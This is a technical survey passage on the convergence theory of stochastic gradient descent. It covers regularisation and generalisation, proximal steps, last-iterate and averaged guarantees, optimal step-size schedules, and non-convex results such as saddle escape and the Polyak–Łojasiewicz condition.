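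Without a penalty, a minimiser of a convex training loss can perform badly on new examples. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, w has length at most 1 and 2ⁿ coordinates, where n is the number of training examples. Each example hides about half of the coordinates at random, and the loss is the length of the visible part of w. The best choice is w = 0, with loss zero. But with probability above 63%, at least one coordinate is hidden in all n examples. A unit vector along that coordinate also has zero training loss, but its expected loss on new examples is ½. Adding the penalty makes w = 0 the only minimiser. The failure requires an unusual loss and very many dimensions. It cannot happen with SVMs or logistic regression when the parameters and features are bounded, because the training loss is then close to the expected loss at every w at once.

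### One pass or many

SGD needs no penalty to avoid this failure if it uses each example only once. Each step then uses a fresh example, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected risk. The basic inequality therefore applies directly to the expected risk, and there is no need to bound the gap between that risk and the training loss. After n steps of size D/(G√n), the averaged parameters have an expected excess loss of at most DG/√n on new examples.

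Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues see regularisation here too, since one can rewrite such a method as an approximate solver for a penalised problem. But adding a penalty to another optimiser may not make it as good as single-pass SGD. Amir and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent, even on the penalised training loss, can need on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess loss of ε on new examples, while single-pass SGD needs on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million steps against 10,000. The stability bound above is for the exact minimiser, ŵ, whereas an optimiser stops short of it. If its penalised training loss is still Δ above the minimum, its parameters can be as far as √(2Δ/λ) from ŵ, so the bound is of little use for them until Δ is very small.

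After the first pass, SGD reuses examples, so the fresh-example argument no longer applies. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) covers this case with a stability bound for SGD itself. On smooth convex losses with no penalty, the generalisation gap is at most (2G²/n) Σ η(t). With G = 1, 10,000 examples and a constant step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 2 after a hundred, which is too large to be useful. Taking smaller or fewer steps keeps the bound low.

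With strong convexity, the bound stops growing with the length of the run. For gradient descent, *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) gives a bound of 2G²/(λn), which is 0.005 for λ = 0.04 in the same example. A penalty is therefore most useful when training for a long time on a small dataset. The proof relies on convexity, so it does not explain what weight decay does in deep networks.

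### Penalties with kinks

The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, is a popular penalty because it sets many of them to exactly zero. A linear model then ignores the corresponding features. This penalty has a kink at zero and is not strongly convex, so it does not give the 1/T rate. Plain SGD also handles it badly, because a parameter near zero tends to jump across zero without landing on it.

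Proximal SGD treats the loss and the penalty separately. It first takes an ordinary SGD step on F, which leads to some point u. It then moves to the point v that minimises

ηR(v) + ½‖v − u‖²,

where R is the penalty. For R = λ‖w‖₁, this proximal step moves every coordinate towards zero by ηλ and stops it there if it arrives, an operation called soft-thresholding. With ηλ = 0.05, a coordinate at 0.2 moves to 0.15 and one at 0.03 moves to exactly 0. For the squared-norm penalty, the proximal step divides u by 1 + ηλ. Garrigos and Gower allow R to be infinite in places, so a constraint counts as a penalty too, and the proximal step for it is a projection onto the permitted region.

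Averaging the iterates undoes the sparsity. The vectors (0.2, 0, 0), (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3) each have one non-zero coordinate, but their average has three. Unless positive and negative values cancel, a coordinate of the average is zero only if it was zero in every iterate. Anyone who wants a sparse model therefore has reason to return the last iterate, and needs a convergence guarantee for that iterate.

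### The exact last-iterate formula

Condat and Richtárik (2026), in *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the exact worst case in November 2026. They assume that F is convex and L-smooth, that the noise has variance at most σ², and that R is convex with a proximal step one can compute exactly. The schedule must be fixed in advance, and step sizes up to 3/(2L) are always allowed. Count the steps from 0 to T − 1, and let S(t) be the sum of the step sizes from step t to the end, with S₀ for the whole sum. The expected excess of F + R at the last iterate is then at most

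D²/(4S₀) + Σ η(t)²σ² / (2d(t)), where d(t) = 2S(t+1) + ω(t).

Here ω(t) is η(t)(2 − Lη(t)) for step sizes up to 1/L, and 1/L for larger ones. For every such schedule, the bound is an equality on some problem in T + 1 dimensions.

The term D²/(4S₀) comes from starting at distance D from the minimiser. A one-dimensional example attains it, with F = 0, R(w) = D|w|/(2S₀) and a starting point of w = D. Each step moves w towards zero by η(t)D/(2S₀), so the whole run covers a distance of D/2 and ends at w = D/2, where the loss is D²/(4S₀).

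The sum has one term for each step's noise. The noise displaces the parameters by about η(t)σ, which gives the numerator, and later steps partly correct the displacement. The denominator d(t) measures this correction. It consists mostly of the later step sizes, plus a term ω(t) from the step itself. For example, with two steps of size ½ and L = D = σ = 1, the starting distance contributes 1/4, the first step's noise 1/14 and the last step's noise 1/6, for a total of about 0.49. The last step's noise contributes more than twice as much as the first's because no later step corrects it.

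With a constant step size η, noise contributes about ησ²/(4(k+1)) when k later steps can correct it. These contributions add up to roughly (ησ²/4) ln T, so the logarithm is unavoidable in the worst case. A schedule that decreases towards the end avoids the logarithm. The best schedule under this formula is strictly decreasing and close to linear decay. For F = 0, D = σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the best constant step size gives a guarantee of 0.0156 and the best schedule gives 0.0100.

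Bounded variance is a strong assumption, since the noise may grow with the distance from the minimiser. Vaidyan, Friedlander and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Convergence Rate of the Last Iterate of Stochastic Proximal Algorithms*, drop it when the loss on each example is convex and smooth. They prove a last-iterate rate of 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, but not an exact worst case.

### Why the proximal step has a price

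Grimmer and Shen had already proved the corresponding formula for SGD without a penalty. It has 4S₀ + 2/L in place of 4S₀, and 1/L in place of ω(t). The first change makes the bound smaller, and so does the second when the step size is below 1/L; otherwise the noise terms are equal. In the two-step example, the total is 0.35 instead of 0.49. Since both formulas are exact, Condat and Richtárik conclude that the difference comes from the proximal step, not from a weakness in their proof.

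Part of the disadvantage comes from how a proximal step handles noise. In plain SGD, noise with mean zero does not change the average position after a step. Soft-thresholding is not linear, so it can shift the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and a noiseless gradient step would land at exactly 0.05, which soft-thresholding moves to 0. If noise adds or subtracts 0.02 with equal probability, the result is 0.02 or 0, which averages 0.01. This shift is proportional to the size of the noise, whereas on a smooth loss the expected increase in loss from small noise is proportional to the square of its size.

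Condat and Richtárik prove that such a shift does not ruin the guarantee. It does harm proportional to the noise only where the noiseless step makes more progress than the proof requires, and the extra progress offsets that harm. With the best schedule in each case, the guarantee with a regulariser is still weaker, but in long runs both approach Dσ/√T, and the difference between them shrinks faster, as T^(−3/4).

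## Should one return the last iterate or an average?

For a run of known length T on a convex Lipschitz loss, a step size that falls linearly to zero gives the last iterate the same DG/√T guarantee as an average of the iterates. When T is unknown, an average can still achieve the 1/√T rate, but the last iterate's guarantee is worse by a factor of order √(ln T), whatever the schedule. Decay and averaging both work by reducing the effect of gradient noise on the returned parameters, which is easiest to see for averaging on a quadratic.

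### Averaging on a noisy quadratic

Take F(w) = ½hw² again, with gradient estimates hw(t) + ξ(t), where the noise terms ξ(t) are independent with mean zero and variance σ². At a constant step size η, the last iterate stays at the noise floor no matter how long training continues. Ruppert (1988) and Polyak (1990) proposed keeping the same updates but returning the mean of the iterates, w̄.

To see what this achieves, rearrange the SGD update as

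hw(t) + ξ(t) = (w(t) − w(t+1))/η

and average both sides over the T steps. On the right, everything cancels except the two ends. With ξ̄ for the mean of the noise terms,

w̄ = −ξ̄/h + (w(1) − w(T+1))/(ηhT).

The mean of T independent noise terms has variance σ²/T, so the term −ξ̄/h contributes σ²/(2hT) to the expected excess loss, whatever the step size. For h = σ = 1 and T = 10,000, this is 0.00005. The 1/t schedule reached the same value in the coin-toss example but, unlike averaging, it depended on knowing the curvature.

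Averaging increases the other term, because the influence of the starting point decays geometrically in the last iterate but only as 1/(ηhT) in the average. The table gives the expected excess loss for h = σ = 1, a start at w = 1 and T = 10,000.

| η | Last iterate | Average of all iterates | Average of the last half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0263 | 0.00005 | 0.00010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
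| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.0050 | 0.00008 |

At a step size of 0.001, the full average is twenty times worse than the last iterate because it includes the many early iterates that were still moving from w = 1 towards the minimum. Averaging only the second half of the run removes nearly all of that error.

The calculation requires the gradient to be linear in w. On other losses, the average *gradient* still tends to zero, but it differs from the gradient at the average point. With a constant step size, w̄ then settles a small distance from the minimum, and this distance shrinks with the step size.

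### Which iterates to average

For convex Lipschitz losses, the plain average already has the best possible rate, but for strongly convex losses with kinks it may not. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011) proved in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* that its error in the second case can be of order (ln T)/T, where 1/T is achievable. The early iterates cause the extra ln T factor. If the excess loss at step t is about 1/t, its mean over the whole run is about (ln T)/T, but its mean over the last half is only about 1.4/T. Rakhlin and colleagues therefore averaged only a final portion of the run (suffix averaging), which restored the 1/T rate.

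The size of the averaged portion matters little. Shamir and Zhang (2012), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization*, proved a bound for the average of the last fraction α of the iterates that grows only as 1 + ln(1/α) when α is small. Averaging the last 1% of the iterates gives a bound 3.3 times as large as averaging the last half.

Suffix averaging has a practical drawback, which is that one must know when to start. Shamir and Zhang's alternative is a running average that gradually discounts old iterates:

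w̄(t) = (1 − (k+1)/(t+k)) w̄(t−1) + ((k+1)/(t+k)) w(t).

Setting k = 0 gives the plain average, and larger values give iterate t a weight roughly proportional to t^k. With k = 3, the first half of the run gets about 6% of the weight. This average has the best possible rate for both convex and strongly convex losses, and it can be computed without knowing the horizon or storing the iterates. In Shamir and Zhang's experiments on three SVM datasets, it was the best method or close to it. Suffix averaging did about as well, and the plain average was clearly worse.

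### The cost of returning the last iterate

Practitioners usually deploy the last iterate, which, unlike an average, keeps the sparsity produced by proximal SGD. Shamir and Zhang gave the first bound on the last iterate's error after a finite number of steps for non-smooth convex losses. Their argument is simplest for a constant step size.

Apply the basic inequality to the last k + 1 steps only, and measure distances from w(T−k), the iterate where this stretch begins, instead of from w*. The starting distance is now zero, so only the noise term is left. The average loss over these k + 1 iterates therefore exceeds the loss at w(T−k) by at most ηG²/2. Dropping w(T−k) from the average then raises the average by at most ηG²/(2k). Now drop the iterates one at a time, oldest first, until only w(T) remains. The total increase is at most

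(ηG²/2)(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T−1)).

The sum in brackets, H, is about ln T + 0.58. Adding the earlier bound for the average gives a bound of D²/(2ηT) + (ηG²/2)(1 + H) for the last iterate. With the best constant step size, this bound equals √(1 + H) · DG/√T. At T = 1,000,000, the factor √(1 + H) is 3.9.

For step sizes of D/(G√t), where D is now the diameter of a bounded region, Shamir and Zhang's bound is (4 + 2 ln T) DG/√T. They did not know whether the logarithm was necessary or a weakness of the proof. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018), in *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent*, showed that it is necessary by constructing a convex Lipschitz function on which even noiseless gradient descent, with standard step sizes, ends with an error of order (ln T)/√T. For strongly convex losses they found a similar example with error (ln T)/T. They also proved that SGD's last iterate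 meets both rates with high probability, not only in expectation.

The hard function is the maximum of many linear functions. Each step lowers whichever of these is currently highest, but it also moves the parameters along a coordinate that no earlier step has used, which raises the linear functions that later steps will lower. Those later steps undo only part of this increase. A step with k steps after it leaves an error of about η/k, and these errors add up to about η ln T.

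The construction needs a new dimension for every step. *The Convergence Rate of SGD's Final Iterate* (2021) adapts it to d dimensions, where d is at most T, by keeping the parameters fixed until the last d steps. The lower bound for strongly convex losses then becomes (ln d)/T. This construction therefore adds little to the last iterate's error in a problem with few parameters, but a neural network usually has far more parameters than training steps.

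### Decaying the step size towards a known end

The lower bound of Harvey and colleagues applies to standard step sizes. In 2019 Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli removed the logarithm with a schedule that depends on T. The schedule halves the step size halfway through the run, halves it again halfway through what remains, and so on, so the step size falls roughly linearly to zero.

The straight line itself does even better. Zamani and Glineur proved in 2023 that linear decay is exactly optimal for the last iterate of noiseless gradient descent on convex Lipschitz losses. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, extended the guarantee to SGD. With

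η(t) = (D/(G√T))(1 − t/T),

the last iterate's expected excess loss is at most DG/√T, the same as the bound for the average at the best constant step size, including the constant.

The connection with averaging is direct. In a run with constant step size η, the gradient g(t) affects every iterate after step t, which is T − t of the T iterates. The average of the iterates is therefore

w̄ = w(1) − η Σ (1 − t/T) g(t).

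A run with linear decay from η ends at exactly this point if it uses the same gradients. The gradients generally differ, because the run evaluates them at different parameters. On a linear loss with the same noise, the gradients do not depend on the parameters, so the two results are the same.

Defazio and colleagues prove the general case using a second sequence, z(t), which takes full-sized steps using the gradients computed at w(t). They first show that, in expectation, the excess loss at w(T) is at most the average of ⟨g(t), z(t) − w*⟩. The usual argument from the basic inequality then bounds that average by DG/√T. The first inequality holds even if the full-sized steps are not SGD steps, so the same construction can turn any method with a suitable bound on that average into one with a last-iterate guarantee.

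### Why the horizon matters

An *anytime guarantee* is a bound that holds at every step for one schedule that does not depend on the horizon T. Jain and colleagues conjectured that no such schedule could achieve the 1/√T rate for the last iterate. Kornowski and Shamir proved this in 2026, showing that the best possible anytime rate for the last iterate is √(ln T / T), even when the gradients have no noise.

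Their proof first assumes that some schedule guarantees an error of at most φ/√t at every step t, where φ may grow slowly. Up to constants, and with D = G = 1, this guarantee restricts the schedule in three ways.

- *Each step must be at most about φ/√t.* On a loss with a kink at its minimum, a run can land exactly on the minimum just before a large step. The subgradient there need not be zero, so the step moves the parameters away by its full size, and the run may stop at that moment.
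- *The steps up to T must add up to at least about √T/φ.* Otherwise gradient descent makes too little progress on a shallow quadratic.
- *The steps up to T can add up to at most about φ√T/ln T.* If the steps between T and 2T are larger in total than this, a maximum of linear functions built for that particular schedule gives too large an error somewhere in the interval. Adding up the limits over successive doublings of T gives the limit for the whole run.

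The lower limit √T/φ can be below the upper limit φ√T/ln T only if φ² is at least about ln T, which gives the theorem.

Kornowski and Shamir also found a schedule that achieves this rate. Its steps are slightly smaller than usual, about D/(G√(t(1 + ln t))), and it guarantees an error of about 3DG√((1 + ln T)/T). At a million steps this is 11.5 times DG/√T, compared with 31.6 times for Shamir and Zhang's bound. The lower bound has a much smaller constant, about a thousandth, so it settles the rate for large T but doesn't show that a run of a million steps must lose noticeable accuracy.

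The theorem still allows the 1/√T rate at selected stopping times. Running a horizon-dependent schedule for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on guarantees that rate at the end of each block, but not in the middle of one. Nobody yet knows whether good stopping times must always be this sparse, or whether a similar theorem holds for strongly convex losses. For those losses, the known last-iterate rates are 1/T when the horizon is known in advance and (ln T)/T when it is not.

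### A bound for any schedule

Defazio and colleagues also bounded the last iterate's error for an arbitrary schedule. In the form that Schaipp and colleagues use, with the gradient bound G the same at every step, the expected excess loss is at most

D²/(2 Σ η(t)) + G² Σ η(t)²/(2 Σ η(t)) + (G²/2) Σ r(k) m(k),

where the last sum runs over k from 1 to T − 1 and

r(k) = η(k) / (η(k+1) + … + η(T)),

m(k) = (η(k)² + … + η(T)²) / (η(k) + … + η(T)).

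The D² term and the G² term beside it are the basic inequality's bound for the average. The final term is the increase in the bound from returning the last iterate instead. In it, r(k) compares step k with all the later steps, which must correct its errors, and m(k) is a weighted mean of the step sizes from k onwards. The final term is large if the run stops soon after large steps.

For a constant step size η, r(k) is 1/(T − k) and m(k) is η, so the products add up to ηH, and the logarithm reappears. Under linear decay, r(k) is about 2/(T − k), but m(k) is about two thirds of the current step size, which is proportional to T − k. The factors of T − k cancel, so every step contributes about the same amount, 4/(3T) times the peak step size, and the total has no logarithm.

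The table evaluates the bound at T = 1,000,000, using the best peak step size for each schedule.

| Schedule | Best peak, in units of D/(G√T) | Bound, in units of DG/√T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| WSD, cooldown in the last fifth | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| Linear decay | 1.00 | 2.0 |

As T grows, only the constant schedule's factor keeps growing. A final cooldown therefore removes the logarithm even if it takes up only a fifth of the run, and also permits a larger peak step size. The factor of 2.0 for linear decay is an overestimate, since the proof specific to that schedule gives 1. The differences between the last three rows are too small to rank their schedules with confidence.

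The best schedule depends on how the gradient norms vary during training. Defazio and colleagues record the norms in one run, set v(t) = 1/‖g(t)‖², and choose each step size for the next run in proportion to v(t) times the sum of all later values of v. Constant norms give linear decay again. Large gradients early in the run give small early steps, which act as a warmup. They tested this on eight logistic-regression problems with Adam, using variants of the formula suited to it. Linear decay matched or beat cosine on all eight, and the refined schedules improved on both in most cases. On one dataset, the training error fell from 11.3% with linear decay to 10.1%. The method fails if the gradients vanish near the end of the first run, as they do on CIFAR-10, because the formula then gives very large final steps and training diverges.

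### The exact optimum for smooth losses

The results so far allow kinks and bound the size of the gradient estimates. Grimmer and Shen (2026), in *Exact Theory and Optimal Stepsizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume instead that the loss is convex and L-smooth and that the noise has variance at most σ². In the notation of Condat and Richtárik's later proximal version, where steps count from 0 and S(t) is the sum of the step sizes from step t on, they prove that the last iterate's expected excess loss is at most

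D²/(4S(0) + 2/L) + Σ η(t)²σ² / (2(2S(t+1) + 1/L)).

The bound holds for step sizes up to 3/(2L), and some problem in T + 1 dimensions attains it exactly. In that problem, the noise at each step moves the parameters along a different coordinate. The loss has a constant slope along that coordinate except close to zero, so later steps bring the coordinate back at a steady rate and undo just under half of the displacement by the end. The final loss is the same for every outcome of the noise.

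Because the formula is exact, minimising it gives the best possible fixed schedule. Unless the noise is very small, this schedule is unique, decreases at every step and is close to

η(t) = (D/(σ√T))(1 − (t+1)/T) + √(D/(σL)) / T^(3/4).

The optimal schedule decays the step size linearly to a small positive value instead of zero. For D = σ = L = 1 and T = 10,000, the step size falls from 0.011 to 0.001, which guarantees an excess loss of at most about 0.0090. The best constant step size guarantees 0.0106, so decay improves the worst case by only about 15% at this length. In long runs, the optimal guarantee approaches σD/√T, a quarter of the best earlier guarantee for the last iterate, which Liu and Zhou proved for a linearly decaying schedule.

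For noiseless gradient descent, schedules with occasional very long steps converge faster than any constant step size below 2/L. Grimmer and Shen's theorem also implies that such schedules cannot improve the worst case once the noise is moderate.

### Single runs and vanishing noise

These theorems bound the expected loss at a chosen step. Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026), in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*, instead study how fast the loss falls along a single run that continues for ever. They show that averaging can then improve the rate by much more than a logarithmic factor. Up to logarithmic factors, the best rate for the last iterate that holds with probability one is T^(−1/3) for smooth convex losses whose gradient is zero at the minimum. It is T^(−1/4) for losses with kinks, or when the minimum lies on the boundary of the permitted region with a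 nonzero gradient there. A suitable average comes arbitrarily close to T^(−1/2) for smooth losses. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01, 0.03 and 0.001 after a million steps.

The slow rates come from rare, very large noise, which a variance bound allows. In Ou and colleagues' examples, such shocks never stop occurring, and each one temporarily worsens the last iterate. Averaging spreads each shock's effect over the whole run. If large noise is exponentially unlikely, high-probability bounds like those of Harvey and colleagues imply that the last iterate also loses only logarithmic factors along a single run.

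At the other extreme, the noise may vanish at the minimum because one model fits every training example perfectly. Schliserman and Koren (2026) study this case in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, assuming that the loss on each example is convex and L-smooth. They prove that for any constant step size below 2/L, the last iterate's error falls as 1/T up to a factor of (ln T)³. The average achieves 1/T without the logarithms, and so does the last iterate on quadratic losses. A fast rate therefore requires neither decay nor averaging here. However, the constant in the general bound is above 1,000, and at T = 1,000,000 and η = 1/L the bound is still about 3.4LD², which exceeds the largest possible loss at the starting point.

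### Two ways of cancelling the same noise

An average gives every noise term the same small weight. Decaying the step size has a similar effect on the last iterate, because late noise, which has few steps left to correct it, enters with a small step size. In Grimmer and Shen's worst case, noise from each step adds almost exactly the same amount to the final loss under the near-linear schedule above.

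Linear decay and averaging perform differently on some losses. On the quadratic from the start of this section, with h = σ = 1 and T = 10,000, linear decay from a peak of 0.1 leaves an excess loss of 0.0007. This is far below the 0.026 for a constant step size but fourteen times the 0.00005 for the average. The curvature pulls the parameters towards the minimum so strongly that most of the noise has little effect by the end of the run. The remaining error comes mainly from the last few hundred steps, so fewer noise terms are available to cancel one another. Lowering the peak to 0.001 means that noise from more steps still affects the final parameters, and it reduces the excess loss to 0.00009, close to what averaging the last half achieves.

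## What can still be proved when the loss is not convex?

On a smooth non-convex loss, SGD still reaches points where the gradient is small. The proof is as short as in the convex case, but the guarantee is much weaker. It requires far more steps and applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run, which may be near a saddle point or a poor local minimum. Proving more requires stronger assumptions, because finding even an approximate global minimum of a general non-convex function is intractable. The best-known assumptions that restore global convergence are the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and extreme width in a neural network.

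### The descent inequality

The convex proof tracked the distance to a minimiser w*. Without convexity, a step against the gradient may lead away from every minimiser, so the proof tracks the loss instead. An L-smooth function never rises above its tangent by more than a fixed quadratic:

F(v) ≤ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩ + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

This is the descent inequality, and Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, derived the standard result from it. Let the gradient noise have variance at most σ². Substitute the SGD step v = w(t) − ηg(t) and average over the minibatch:

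E[F(w(t+1))] ≤ F(w(t)) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇F(w(t))‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

For η ≤ 1/L, the factor in brackets is at least ½. Add up the inequalities for T steps. The losses cancel except the first and the last, which differ by at most the initial excess loss Δ = F(w(1)) − inf F. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

average of E‖∇F(w(t))‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

As in the convex bound, only the first term shrinks with time. The two are equal at η = √(2Δ/(LT))/σ, where the sum is σ√(8LΔ/T). Bringing the root-mean-square gradient norm down to ε therefore takes

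T = 8LΔσ²/ε⁴

steps. With Δ = L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 8 × 10⁸ steps of size 0.00005, and each further tenfold improvement costs 10,000 times as many. (Ghadimi and Lan write the rate as 1/ε² because their ε bounds the squared norm.) Most of the cost is due to noise. With exact gradients and η = 1/L, the same argument needs only 2LΔ/ε² steps, or 20,000.

### No method does better

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) prove in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that every method using noisy gradients needs at least a constant times LΔσ²/ε⁴ of them on some smooth loss, so a better proof could not lower the exponent of four.

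Their hard loss is a chain of coordinates. An exact gradient reveals at most one new coordinate at a time, and the gradient's norm stays above ε until the method has discovered on the order of LΔ/ε² of them. Arjevani and colleagues put all the noise on the next undiscovered coordinate. With probability p, the gradient estimate gives that coordinate's slope multiplied by 1/p, and otherwise it gives zero. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance stays within σ² if p is about ε²/σ². For ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and LΔ = 1, the method must find about 10,000 coordinates, each of which takes about 10,000 queries.

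The table compares the best possible rates for reaching a gradient norm of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, with L = Δ = σ = 1.

| Loss | Gradients | Queries needed | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | exact | 1/ε | 100 |
| Convex | noisy | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Non-convex | exact | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Non-convex | noisy, mean-squared smooth | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Non-convex | noisy | 1/ε⁴ | 100,000,000 |

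When the loss is convex, gradient noise adds a separate term to the number of gradient evaluations needed without noise, but when the loss is non-convex, it multiplies that number. Mean-squared smoothness means that the gradient estimate from a given minibatch changes, on average, at a bounded rate as the parameters move. Special methods exploit this by evaluating the same minibatch at two points, which plain SGD does not do. Plain SGD also does not achieve the convex rate in the second row. Drori and Shamir showed that it can need 1/ε⁴ steps to make the gradient small even on a convex loss, so part of the slowness comes from measuring progress by the gradient instead of the loss.

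### A random iterate

Ghadimi and Lan's bound is on the average size of the gradient over the run, so it applies to an iterate drawn uniformly at random. At least one iterate must have a gradient no larger than the average, but identifying it would require computing the full gradient at every step. The bound does not determine how large the gradient is at the last iterate.

The squared gradient norm at the drawn iterate can also be far above its bound. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 100 times the bound with probability at most 1%, and offsetting that factor of 100 with a longer run would take 10,000 times as many steps. Ghadimi and Lan instead make several independent runs, draw one iterate from each, and keep the one with the smallest gradient as estimated on a fresh sample. Each draw has at least an even chance of being within twice the bound, so with eight runs the probability that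 every draw exceeds that level is at most 1 in 256.

Because the last iterate plays no special part in this theory, different schedules have nearly the same guarantees. Ghadimi and Lan get the same rate from a constant step size, one that falls as t^(−1/4), and one that grows as √t. The convex theory's reasons for a final cooldown do not apply here.

Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the almost sure convergence of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex problems*, prove a result for the last iterate, but without a general rate. They assume step sizes proportional to 1/t^p with ½ < p ≤ 1, noise with finite variance, and a loss that is smooth, Lipschitz and well behaved far from the origin. Then, with probability one, the loss converges and the parameters approach a connected set of stationary points. This is stronger than Weissmann's theorem, which shows only that the gradient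 norm repeatedly comes close to zero. Mertikopoulos and colleagues do prove a rate near a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the run stays nearby, the expected squared distance to the minimum falls as 1/t^p.

### Two wells

A one-dimensional example shows what else goes wrong. The function

f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4

has two global minima, at w = 1 and w = −1, where f = 0. Between them, at w = 0, is a local maximum with f = ¼. All three are stationary points, so a small gradient alone cannot tell the best point in the neighbourhood from the worst.

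Averaging the iterates is no longer safe, because the mean of the two minima is 0, the top of the hill. Jensen's inequality, which justified averaging in the convex proof, fails here by the largest amount possible between the wells. Averaging iterates that all lie close to one minimum is still harmless, which matters for the moving averages used in deep learning.

Adding a penalty does not usefully restore convexity either. With (λ/2)w² added to f, the minima move to ±√(1 − λ) for λ < 1, where f equals λ²/4. The second derivative of the sum is 3w² − 1 + λ, which is non-negative everywhere only if λ ≥ 1. At λ = 1, the smallest penalty that makes the problem convex, the two minima have merged into a single solution at 0, which is the local maximum of f.

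Functions that a quadratic penalty can make convex are called *weakly convex*. They include every L-smooth function, with λ = L, and some functions with kinks, such as |w² − 1|. The penalty does not move the solutions if it is centred on the current parameters w, so that we minimise F(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖² over v. For the double well with λ > 1 and w = 1, the minimiser is v = 1, so the solution does not move. The distance between w and the minimiser v measures how far w is from stationary, even where kinks keep the gradient from vanishing. Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved in 2018 that SGD on weakly convex Lipschitz losses brings λ times this distance below ε within O(1/ε⁴) steps. The guarantee is again about stationary points, which need not be minima. In the double well, w = 0 gives v = 0, so the distance is zero even though w = 0 is not a minimum.

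### Avoiding saddles

Saddles need at least two parameters. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, trained on the single example with input 1 and target 1, has loss ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, but the loss falls if a and b increase together from zero. Gradient descent with exact gradients and small steps, started at (1, −1), keeps b = −a and converges to this saddle.

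A little noise prevents that. Near the saddle, each step multiplies a + b by about 1 + η, so any deviation grows exponentially. At η = 0.01, with noise of standard deviation 1 along the escape direction, the typical displacement reaches 0.5 after about 200 steps. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, it takes about 660 steps.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general version. They call a stationary point a *strict saddle* if the loss curves downwards from it in at least one direction, so the local maximum of the double well counts. For step sizes proportional to 1/t^p with 0 < p ≤ 1, SGD has zero probability of converging to a given set of strict saddles, wherever it starts. The theorem assumes that the curvatures at points in the set stay bounded away from zero, except in directions where the curvature is zero throughout the set.

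The theorem also requires bounded noise that pushes in every direction by at least a fixed amount on average. Minibatch noise is a linear combination of the example gradients, so with fewer examples than parameters it is zero in some directions. The theorem therefore does not cover such a network unless one adds extra noise. It also does not cover flat stationary points, such as w = 0 for w³, and it does not bound how long SGD may stay near a saddle.

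### Waiting for a global minimum

Leaving a local minimum is much harder than leaving a saddle, because the noise has to carry the parameters uphill. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, calculate how long this takes at a constant step size. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction, the expected number of steps to reach a global minimum is roughly

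exp(2B/(ησ²)),

where B, in their worked example, is the largest climb that SGD may face on the way.

That example has three wells, and SGD starts in the middle one, with the global minimum on one side. It may first fall into the well on the other side, which is deeper than the middle one. The climb out of that deeper well determines the expected time to reach the global minimum, even though a shorter route exists. In 500 runs at each of several step sizes, the logarithm of the average time grew with 1/η at close to the predicted slope.

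For the double well, B = ¼. Suppose we tilt it very slightly, so that only one well is a global minimum, and start in the other. With σ = 1, the formula gives about 150 steps to escape at η = 0.1, 22,000 at η = 0.05 and 5 × 10²¹ at η = 0.01. Small steps therefore help SGD settle into a well but can keep it in the wrong one for a very long time. This conflict does not arise in the convex theory, where there is only one well.

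However long SGD runs, it may not spend most of its time near the global minimum. With a constant step size, it keeps moving among the wells of the loss. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that it then spends exponentially more time near some minimisers than near any saddle or maximum. Which minimisers these are depends on the noise as well as the loss. If the noise is stronger in the deeper of two wells, SGD leaves that well more easily and may spend most of its time in the shallower one.

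### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The PL condition, ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − inf F), rules out all of these traps, because wherever the gradient is zero the loss must be at its minimum. The proof of global convergence then takes two lines. By the descent inequality, an exact gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L). By the PL condition, that is at least μ/L times the current excess loss, so

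F(w(t+1)) − inf F ≤ (1 − μ/L)(F(w(t)) − inf F).

With noise and a constant step size η ≤ 1/L, by the same argument, each step multiplies the expected excess loss by at most 1 − ημ and adds at most Lη²σ²/2. The expected excess loss therefore falls geometrically towards a floor of at most ηLσ²/(2μ), the same bound as for strongly convex losses. The bound applies to the loss itself at the last iterate, so it recovers most of the guarantees lost in the general non-convex case.

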